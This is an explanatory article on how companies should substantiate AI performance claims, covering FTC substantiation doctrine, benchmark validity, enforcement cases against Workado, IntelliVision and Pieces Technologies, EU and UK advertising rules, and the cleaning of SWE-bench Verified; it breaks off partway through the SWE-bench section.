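# Substantiating AI Performance Claims: Internal Testing and Third-Party Verification Before Marketing

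## What an AI performance claim asserts and what could support it

An AI performance claim is a company's statement about how well its AI product does a job, for example that a transcription service is 98% accurate or that a support chatbot settles most customer requests without human help. Companies make these claims in advertisements, product pages, sales presentations and contract bids. Substantiation is the evidence a company has for a claim at the time it makes it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, tells advertisers that they need this evidence before an ad runs.

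### Kinds of claim

Only objective claims need evidence, meaning claims that a test could show to be true or false. "Resolves 96% of refund requests correctly" is one example. On its own, "a smarter way to handle refunds" is too vague to test, and lawyers call such claims puffery. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a law firm's guide, describes two kinds of puffery: statements too subjective to prove or disprove, and exaggerations so large that nobody is likely to believe them.

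Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on the words around it. The FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception describes a seller of television antennas who defended the phrase "electronic miracle" as puffery. The Commission disagreed because, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would add to the impression that this antenna was better than others. AI marketing uses many similar phrases. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists words like "intelligent" and "deep learning", used without technical detail, as one form of AI washing, the practice of overstating what a product's AI does. "Intelligent" is hard to test on its own, but next to a percentage it probably makes the percentage more believable.

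A claim can also be express or implied. In the FTC's example, a mouthwash ad that says "prevents colds" makes an express claim. An ad that says "kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same thing, because a reasonable reader would infer it, so the advertiser still needs proof that the mouthwash prevents colds. Omissions can mislead too, as when a company advertises a set of books without disclosing that they are abridged. If an ad has several reasonable readings and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. This matters a great deal for percentages, which nearly always have several reasonable readings. The FTC's statement on substantiation (1984) also treats every objective claim as implying that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, meaning that they already have adequate evidence.

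Finally, a claim may be absolute ("resolves 96%") or comparative ("resolves more than any other agent"). A comparative claim takes more work to support, because the company has to test the products being compared on the same cases and mark them the same way. But readers often interpret an absolute claim as comparative. A shop owner who sees 96%, for example, will probably assume that the current staff do worse.

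### What "98% accurate" leaves open

A buyer who reads "98% accurate" does not know which version of the product was tested. Vendors often replace the AI model inside a product or rewrite its instructions, so the score may come from an earlier version.

The buyer also doesn't know which cases the figure covers. In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ meaningfully, and evaluators who report a single number often don't say which one they mean.

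An accuracy claim also depends on how answers are graded. "Accurate" could mean that an answer was identical to a reference answer, or that a human grader or another AI model judged it good enough. The company chooses which cases to count in the denominator, too. If a product receives 1,000 cases, declines 300 hard ones and gets 686 of the remaining 700 right, it is 98% accurate on the cases it attempted and 68.6% accurate on all the cases it received.

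A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If 98 of every 100 card payments are legitimate, a program that approves every payment is 98% accurate even though it catches no fraud.

The last gap is consistency, which an average score alone does not show. NIST describes two groups of test questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a set of language models averaged about 83% each. A model tended to get the same result each time it was given the same table question, but its results varied more on the fallacy questions.

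### A refund agent and its 96%

Consider an invented vendor that sells an AI refund agent, software that reads a customer's request and deals with it. The vendor's staff put together 500 refund requests, choosing and cleaning them, and the agent handled 480 correctly. Since 480/500 is 0.96, the marketing department wants to advertise "resolves 96% of refund requests correctly". A buyer would take that sentence to mean quite a lot:

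- The agent on sale is the one that took the test.
- The 96% applies to the buyer's own customers, including the angry ones, the ones who write in Spanish and the ones who have lost their order number.
- "Resolves" means that the matter ended there and no employee had to step in.
- "Correctly" means correctly under the buyer's refund policy.
- The same request would get the same decision tomorrow.
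- The remaining 4% are ordinary slips, as opposed to, say, large payments to fraudsters.

The test supports a much narrower claim, that one version of the agent correctly handled 480 of 500 chosen requests, as judged by the vendor. The agent could well do worse on live requests. Even if its 96% accuracy held everywhere, a retailer with 10,000 requests a month would see 400 wrong decisions.

AI testers have terms for describing the difference between the two readings. The 500 requests are a curated evaluation set, meaning that someone selected and cleaned them rather than drawing them at random from real use. A benchmark is a shared, fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The target population is every case the claim covers as readers understand it, which here means every refund request that buyers' customers will send. NIST's generalized accuracy covers a somewhat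 narrower set, because the "similar questions" here would be other requests of the kind the vendor's staff tend to pick. The test setup is everything around the model during the test, such as its prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grading.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that many benchmarks are presented as measuring mathematical reasoning, but people care whether a system can actually do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes. For the refund agent, the construct is the ability to resolve a request. If the vendor's graders checked only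 whether the agent chose "approve" or "refuse", they measured only its ability to decide, and an agent that approved a refund but paid the wrong customer would pass.

Published benchmarks have this problem too. If tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" measured separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank AI models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed about as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss part of the ability in question. *Validity*,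 a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats validity as a conclusion that someone has to support with evidence and that scores alone don't establish.

A product's reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs, small changes in input and different conditions. In a letter to NIST, researchers at Princeton University quoted the institute's own definition, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time. The refund agent might score 96% because it always fails the same 20 of the 500 requests and no others, or because it fails any request at random one time in 25. In the first case, a buyer could send the difficult type of request to staff, provided that someone can recognize it. In the second, staff would have to check every request.

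### From the product to the reader's belief

To make a performance claim, a company tests a product, gets a result, and writes a sentence about it, from which the reader forms a belief. Something can go wrong at each of these steps.

A company may test something other than what it sells. Elsayed gives the example of a service that is advertised as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy" but has humans in the loop, so the figure did not measure the machine alone. The test can also be too easy without anyone noticing, for example because the model's training data contained the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination.

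A test result depends on how the answers are graded and which ones are counted. Suppose the refund vendor had started with 525 requests and dropped 25 as "ambiguous", and the agent would have failed all of those. The score on the full set would have been 480/525, or 91.4%, instead of 480/500, or 96%. The vendor may have dropped them honestly, since some requests have no right answer, but doing so still raised the score.

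When a test result becomes a marketing claim, its qualifiers drop out. For example, "480 of 500 requests that we selected, in our own test" becomes "96% of refund requests". A good product does not make an unsound claim acceptable. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority states in *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* that its advertising code applies to ads, not to the products in them.

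Finally, readers fill in whatever the claim omits. Restoring the qualifiers in small print may not help because, as the FTC observed, reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Most of these errors probably inflate the figure or what readers believe about it, because the company makes nearly all the choices behind the claim and benefits from a high figure.

### What an "AI" label does to expectations

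*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) isolated this last link by changing only a product's description. Each of 28 students used an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions, in varying order, and the mouse worked the same way each time. One description did not mention AI. In another, the students read that a machine-learning model would smooth and speed up their cursor movements, and the experimenters staged a small connection error to make this believable. In the third, the students rested a hand on a fake sensor that supposedly tuned the mouse to their pulse and sweat.

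Each student clicked 675 times on targets of different widths and distances, a task researchers have used for decades to rate pointing devices. A target's difficulty is log₂(2D/W), where D is its distance and W its width. Dividing difficulty by movement time gives throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy in bits per second. Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other configurations, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better).

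| Average | No AI label | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.00% | 8.21% | 8.97% |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about two points on a seven-point scale. Speed, errors and workload did not differ significantly. Usability ratings differed significantly in one standard analysis (p = 0.02), with the elaborate sensor story rated lowest, but the ratings violated that analysis's assumptions, and the difference was not significant in a test that doesn't make those assumptions (p = 0.10).

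The expectation result looks solid for these students, though they already knew about all three descriptions when they answered the question, which encouraged them to contrast them. The null results deserve more caution. With 28 people, the study could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, and nearly all the participants came from technical fields. Pointing at targets is also very different from trusting software with refunds.

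In interviews afterwards, students called the "predictive AI" mouse "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked about deception. This is a good reason to distrust testimonials as evidence of performance. The FTC likewise advises that statements from satisfied customers are usually not enough to support a claim that requires objective evaluation.

### Who can check

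The FTC reasoned in 1983 that sellers have little incentive to misrepresent a product that is cheap, bought often and easy to judge, because they want repeat business. AI software for companies tends to meet none of these conditions. A contract may run for a year, switching is a nuisance, and a company can't tell that a refund was wrongly refused until someone checks the file.

A trial period provides only limited evidence of an agent's accuracy. Suppose a retailer tries the refund agent on 50 requests and checks each decision by hand. If the agent's true accuracy is 96%, the retailer should expect two errors. But an agent with 92% accuracy, and so twice the error rate, would still make two errors or fewer in about 23% of such trials. To tell the two apart with any confidence, the retailer would have to check several hundred decisions, which is presumably the kind of work it wanted the agent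 to take over.

Buyers probably don't punish exaggeration afterwards, either. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, showed 401 US adults scenarios about a fictitious health insurer. Participants' attitudes and willingness to renew were no worse when the company falsely claimed to use AI than when it claimed this truthfully, even though they learned what the company was really doing. Falsely denying the use of AI did hurt the company. The study tested claims about whether the company used AI at all, and a false accuracy figure might anger people more, but the result gives little reason to rely on buyers to discipline companies that exaggerate.

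So the evidence mostly has to come from elsewhere. Public benchmarks are cheap and let a buyer compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. A benchmark usually scores a general model, but the refund vendor sells that model combined with its own prompts, tools and refund rules.

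The company's own tests can run the actual product on realistic cases, and the company has easier access to both than anyone else. These tests are also the easiest evidence to bias, intentionally or not, because the company chooses the cases and grades the answers. The refund agent's 96% figure is based entirely on such a test.

Third-party testing is done by a body that neither made the product nor sells it. An outside tester can keep the questions secret. NIST does this in a programme from July 2026 that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But an outside tester can only test what the company hands over, and someone has to pay for the work.

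## The legal rule that evidence must come before the claim

A US company that advertises an objective claim without adequate evidence breaks the law as soon as the ad runs, even if later tests show that the claim was true. The rule is based on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. The FTC explained the rule in its 1984 statement on substantiation, which it attached to its decision against Thompson Medical, a seller of pain-relief cream. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1986.

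### Why a true claim can still be deceptive

An objective claim implies that the vendor has evidence for it, and the FTC reasons that this matters to buyers. They would rely less on the refund vendor's ad if it said that the vendor hadn't properly checked the claim. So a vendor without good grounds for its claim has misled buyers about something that affects their decision, even if the agent turns out to be as accurate as advertised.

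The company must "possess and rely upon" its evidence. If the marketing department made up a number without consulting an engineer's existing test report, the report probably would not count, even if the figures matched. Advertising agencies have the same duty as their clients.

The FTC can therefore accuse a company of making a false claim, making a claim without a reasonable basis, or both. To show that a claim is false, it needs evidence of how the product performs, and the date of that evidence doesn't matter. To show that a claim lacked a reasonable basis, it can ask for the company's evidence and argue that it was inadequate on the day the ad appeared. The second charge is probably easier to prove for AI products, since the agency doesn't have to build its own test.

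Companies must also have evidence in advance for the claims they imply. For example, "resolves" implies that no employee had to step in. The FTC says, however, that it will not pursue far-fetched readings.

### How much evidence is enough

An ad's wording can determine how much evidence the company needs. If the ad says "tests prove" or "studies show", the company must have at least the level of support it advertises. The claim "In independent tests, our agent resolved 96% of requests" requires independent tests, and even an excellent internal test would not be enough. If an ad implies a level of support without stating it, the company needs the amount and type of evidence the ad conveys to readers. The FTC uses consumer surveys and expert testimony to determine what that is.

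This could be a problem for anyone who advertises a percentage. A retailer who sees a figure as specific as 96% may well assume that the vendor measured it on something like ordinary customer requests. If a survey showed that most retailers read the ad this way, the vendor would need a test of that kind.

Where an ad conveys no particular level of support, the FTC assumes that readers expect a "reasonable basis". It decides what is reasonable by looking at six factors:

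- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The factors amount to a rough comparison of what evidence costs with what it is worth, but the FTC gives no weights or formula. A company needs more evidence if a false claim would do a lot of damage, and it may need less if testing is very expensive.

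### The six factors applied to the refund agent

The vendor's claim is specific and numerical, and buyers can't easily check it in a short trial, which is a reason to ask for solid evidence. The type of product suggests a moderate standard, because a refund agent can't injure anyone the way a drug can, but it does decide who gets money.

Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $60 each, and buys an agent advertised as 96% accurate. If the agent's real accuracy is 88%, it makes 1,200 wrong decisions a month instead of 400. The extra 800 errors leave about $48,000 a month with the wrong party. Some of the losses fall on the retailer and some on customers who never saw the ad and had no say in buying the agent.

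The claim is also valuable if it is true. If an employee needs six minutes per request, the retailer spends 1,000 hours a month on refunds, and an accurate agent would save most of that time. A very strict standard could keep useful information from buyers, so this factor weighs against requiring something like a year-long trial at dozens of retailers.

Testing is cheap here. Suppose the vendor drew 2,000 requests at random from its customers' records, with their permission, and paid two people to spend five minutes each checking every decision. That would take about 333 hours and cost roughly $13,300 at $40 an hour. If the claim were false, one retailer could lose more than three times that amount in a month.

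Expert opinion is the hardest factor to apply because experts have not settled on a standard for testing AI agents. Still, few would accept a score on hand-picked cases as a measure of performance on all cases. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy concerns this problem.

On these numbers, the vendor's 480 out of 500 probably isn't a reasonable basis for "resolves 96% of refund requests correctly". A random sample of live requests would be far more convincing and costs little. The vendor could argue that business buyers can ask to see the test report before they sign, which might help its case if the buyer is a large retailer, but the FTC also protects small firms. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the case against Air AI, which the agency accused of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses with unsupported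 claims about earnings and product performance.

### Evidence gathered after the ad

Suppose the vendor runs its ad on 1 March, having tested the agent only on the 500 chosen requests. In June it tests the agent on 2,000 live requests drawn at random, and the agent gets 1,924 right, or 96.2%. The claim was true all along, but if the original test was inadequate, the vendor had still been breaking the law since March.

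The June test can help the vendor, but only at the FTC's discretion. The agency may decide not to sue, because it considers a complaint "often inappropriate" when later evidence proves the claim true. But it won't delay a complaint while a company looks for such evidence.

Later evidence can also show that an apparent flaw in the original test made no practical difference. If the agent did equally well on the chosen requests and on the random ones, the vendor could argue that its staff had not picked easy cases. But the June test can't replace the March one, since the FTC does not let advertisers create entirely new evidence to make up for inadequate old evidence. Finally, if the case goes ahead, the FTC may impose a narrower order on a company whose claim appears to be true.

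Waiting to test is risky in any case. If the June test had come out at 88%, the vendor would have produced evidence that its own ad was false.

### Workado: a detector trained on the wrong kind of text

Three cases show how regulators have applied these ideas to AI products. All three ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulators' evidence. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is much weaker than a finding that it did. The two companies that settled with the FTC neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except for facts needed to establish jurisdiction. The company that settled with Texas denied wrongdoing.

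Workado sold a program that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the official notice of the proposed settlement, the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users mostly wanted to check things like marketing copy. On nonacademic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

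A customer who checks 1,000 such texts would get about 470 mistakes rather than about 20. Chris Mufarrige, an FTC director, said the product did "no better than a coin toss", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*.

The coin comparison is a bit loose. The notice gives 53% as the score on AI-generated text, but the FTC's April 2025 announcement gives it as the score on "general-purpose content". If the test contained only AI-generated text, a program that labelled everything "AI" would have scored 100%, and the 53% doesn't measure how often the detector mistook human writing for AI. Under either description, the score is far below 98%.

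According to the news site CyberScoop, the FTC alleged that Workado "did not build, train or finetune" the model and had taken it from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Many AI products depend on someone else's model, and the companies that sell them may be tempted to rely on the developer's test results as well. Those results can be sound without supporting the seller's claim. Even if the model had scored 98% on academic essays, that result would have supported only a claim about academic essays, and Workado was selling to a different target population.

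The proposed order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" to support them. That evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The timeliness requirement is especially useful for AI products because a detector tested on last year's chatbots may do badly on this year's. Workado must also keep its evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The order requires no payment and lasts 20 years, with exceptions.

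Ordinarily, an advertiser can keep its evidence private until a regulator asks for it. One provision goes further and requires Workado to post a statement describing its evidence on its web pages about the product no later than one day after making a covered claim. Customers and competitors can then notice, for instance, that a company tested its detector only on student essays.

The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Its announcement lists the evidence, record-keeping, email and reporting duties but not the public statement, so it is safest to describe that duty as a term of the proposed order.

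### IntelliVision: "zero bias" and a public league table

IntelliVision sells face recognition software for home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of making several claims without adequate support. The company said its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, and that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video.

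For the accuracy claim, the FTC could use test results that were already public. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithm to NIST, which tests face recognition software from many developers and publishes the results. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), a law firm's account of the complaint, quotes the FTC's allegation that the company's algorithms "were not among the top 100" by performance as of 19 December 2023.

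This is strong evidence against a comparative claim, though a rank doesn't measure how many mistakes the software made. In a crowded field, the algorithm in 120th place might be nearly as accurate as the one in 20th. IntelliVision might also have argued that "the market" meant home security products, since algorithms in NIST's tests don't have to be sold for that purpose. But the company needed evidence for whatever comparison it meant. Results from an outside test that a company enters voluntarily can also be used as evidence against its advertising.

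The FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which claimed to have trained its system on "millions of faces," had used images of about 100,000 different people and then generated variants of those images with software. Variants don't add new people, so a system trained on them is exposed to far less human variety than "millions of faces" suggests.

"Zero bias" is even harder to support. The company would have to show that its software makes the same errors at the same rates for every gender and ethnic group, and no finite test can establish a difference of exactly zero. A company could support a more modest claim, such as "in our test of 5,000 people, error rates for men and women differed by less than half a percentage point", if it had run that test.

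Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" when it makes them. The order defines this standard more fully than the 1984 statement does. The testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as giving accurate and reliable results.

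The order also lists what IntelliVision must record about its tests. It binds only IntelliVision, and only for face recognition, but most of the list carries over easily to other AI products.

| What IntelliVision must record | What the refund vendor would record |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every run of the agent, including runs that scored below 96% |
| The method used | The version tested, the grading instructions and who did the grading |
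| Source and number of images | Where the 500 requests came from and how staff chose them |
| Source and number of different people in the images | How many customers and retailers the requests came from |
| Techniques used to modify the images | How staff cleaned or rewrote the requests |
| Demographic information and skin tone, where collected | Language, customer group and type of request |
| Anything that qualifies, calls into question or contradicts the results | Any requests that staff dropped, and complaints from customers |

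The duty to keep contrary evidence is probably the most demanding requirement. IntelliVision must keep contrary tests, studies and complaints for five years after it last makes the claim in question. If a regulator asked only for supporting evidence, a company could test ten versions of an exam and keep only the best score. Because the other nine scores must also be kept, the company can't honestly rely on the best one alone.

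The company may use tests by outsiders. If it can't get all of their records by reasonable means, it must keep whatever is reasonably available. This concession is sensible, but a claim based on an outside test could end up with fewer supporting records than one based on the company's own.

The order became final in January 2025 and runs for at least 20 years. Like the Workado order, it requires no payment, but each future breach could cost up to $51,744, at the rate the FTC gave in December 2024.

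### Pieces Technologies: what counts as a severe hallucination

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* calls it the first settlement by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software.

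Texas used its general consumer-protection law and needed no special AI statute. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state alleged only that the rate was "likely inaccurate" and that the company's claims "may have violated" the law. The FTC had a stronger case against Workado because it could compare the advertised 98% with a measured 53%.

The meaning of the rate depends on which errors count as severe and whether they are counted per sentence or per note. A company that calls only life-threatening errors severe will report a far lower rate than one that includes every wrong dosage. If Pieces counted errors per sentence, and a typical note has 20 sentences, then 1 error per 100,000 sentences is 1 per 5,000 notes. A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day would see a severe error about every five days. If Pieces counted per note, the hospital would see one about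 every 100 days. Even with an honest definition, the company would have to check hundreds of thousands of outputs to establish a rate this low.

The settlement concentrates on definitions. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Kelley Drye reports that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. Manatt's summary omits this option, so someone who read only that summary would think disclosure was the only way to comply.

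With disclosure, a hospital can see that "severe" has a narrow meaning, but it still has to trust the company's count. An auditor can check the count, but a hospital that sees only the auditor's approval may learn little about what the auditor counted.

Pieces must also tell current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, and it may not make unsubstantiated claims about their accuracy. The company paid nothing under the settlement, but under Texas law a breach would be prima facie evidence of a violation, so a court would presume a violation unless the company showed otherwise.

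The company told HIPAA Journal, a publication about health privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The company says the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can rescind it on request after as little as one year. Because the case never reached trial, nobody has publicly established whether the rate was accurate.

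### Where US policy stands

The Trump administration has narrowed AI enforcement since 2025 but has kept the rule that companies must have evidence before they make a claim. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta calls this a "dual approach", in which the agency has pulled back from restricting AI tools but still pursues companies that make false or unsupported claims about them.

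The main example of the pullback is Rytr, an AI writing service. Under the previous administration, the FTC objected that subscribers could use Rytr to produce fake customer reviews, and the company accepted an order that barred it from offering any review-writing service. The Commission set the order aside in December 2025. It found that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it.

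Rytr's case concerned what customers might do with a product, while Workado's concerned what the company said about its own product. Andrew Ferguson chaired the Commission both when it approved the Workado order and when it dropped the Rytr order. He had also voted for the IntelliVision complaint, which passed 5–0 under the previous chair. These votes give vendors little reason to hope that the new policy has relaxed the evidence rule.

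Later cases support the same conclusion. The FTC accused a media company and two smaller firms of selling an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to the agency, the service did not listen to anyone, and the firms were reselling email lists at a markup. The proposed settlements total $930,000. The proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment. But the FTC alleged outright invention in these cases, so they are less useful for the harder question of how good a genuine test has to be.

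The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) mainly addresses companies that steer a model's answers away from what users reasonably expect, for example to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. The agency argues that undisclosed steering can deceive consumers. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier work on AI, by contrast, largely concerned exaggerated claims about capabilities.

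Part of the proposal does bear on performance claims. In DiResta's summary, a wrong answer from an AI system is not necessarily illegal, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. Disclosures must be clear and prominent enough to change what people expect, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. This would apply quite directly to an advertised 96% or a "severe hallucination rate", though it adds little to the existing rule.

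Critics mostly attacked the part about steering. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the plan to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television ads that promoted sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

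The objection has some merit. Once the terms are clear, a test can show whether an agent resolved 96% of refund requests. But a test often can't settle whether a chatbot's answer on a disputed political subject is "accurate", and an agency that rules on such questions could damage its credibility on simpler ones. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

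The FTC has begun to examine the largest AI developers. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, which are formal orders for information, to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An unnamed source said the demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered marketing materials as well as security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency confirmed the demands on the record but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

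Later that month, an FTC spokesperson also confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The investigation is mainly about safety incidents, and the agency has not publicly accused either company of making an unsupported performance claim. However, the 1984 statement names the civil investigative demand as the tool for obtaining a company's substantiation, and a request for marketing materials would let the agency compare the companies' advertising with their internal records.

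### Proof on demand in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law also expects traders to be able to prove factual claims. Article 12 of the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers, requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence that a factual claim is accurate. If the trader provides no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate.

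That directive would not cover the refund agent, because its buyers are businesses. A separate 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising does cover it and contains a similar power. Authorities can require the evidence for comparative ads within a short time, so a vendor that claims to beat every rival should have the comparison ready.

Neither directive requires the evidence to have existed when the ad first appeared. A vendor that advertised in March and ran its first good test in June broke US law in March. If an EU authority asks for proof in July, the vendor can submit the June test, and the directives give no grounds for rejecting it as late. National law may be stricter, and a vendor that tests only after a regulator's letter arrives may run out of time or get an unfavorable result.

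The British advertising code is closer to the American rule. It requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish any claim that people are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could support. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. The code also covers ads aimed at businesses, so the refund vendor would have been in breach in Britain too from March.

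The authority is a self-regulatory body and cannot impose fines. It publishes its rulings, tells advertisers to withdraw or change their ads, and can refer persistent offenders to public enforcers. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover under British consumer law for unfair practices toward consumers. For marketing to businesses, regulations from 2008 let a court demand evidence for factual claims, much as the EU directive does.

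All these rules cover advertising in general, not AI specifically. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of certain high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. None of the advertising rules specifies how many cases a company must test, where the cases should come from or who should grade them, so the company has to work that out from the claim it intends to make.

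## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

Advertising law lets the company choose its test, and the cheapest evidence is often a published benchmark score. The refund vendor could, for instance, cite the score that the AI model inside its agent earned on τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, if the model did well. How much that score supports the vendor's claim depends on how it was obtained.

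The makers of a benchmark choose tasks, repair or discard the bad ones, and write an answer key. For programming tasks, the key is usually a set of automated tests, small programs that check whether the new code works. Someone then runs a model on every task, a grader marks the results, and the score is the share marked correct. Each step can make the score differ from the model's performance in actual use. This is easiest to see in coding benchmarks, because several teams have rechecked them task by task.

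### How OpenAI chose 500 tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, such as a user's bug report, that the project's programmers have since fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The fix is then run against tests that the model doesn't see. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

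The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, without other solutions in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task whose test passes only if a warning message has exact wording. The programmers had settled on that wording in a discussion the model couldn't read.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers. Three of them independently rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one rater found a serious fault. The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left roughly 540. From these it selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the rest at random.

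OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Anyone who compared the two scores without noticing that the tasks had changed would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved. The new tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so OpenAI seems to have removed mainly impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

The cleaning also made the tasks less like ordinary work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, found that nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and that five projects supplied over 80%. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. Because the developers had removed vague descriptions, the benchmark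 contained few of the half-explained requests that engineers regularly deal with.

Customers send requests that have three reasonable readings, and nobody can fairly grade an answer to one. The refund vendor's staff also had to decide whether to keep such requests when they cleaned their set of 500. One customer wrote "broken AGAIN, sort it out", and might have wanted either a refund or a replacement. The staff could drop that request from the test, but the agent on sale will have to answer requests like it.

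### Tests that reject correct code

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, so it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

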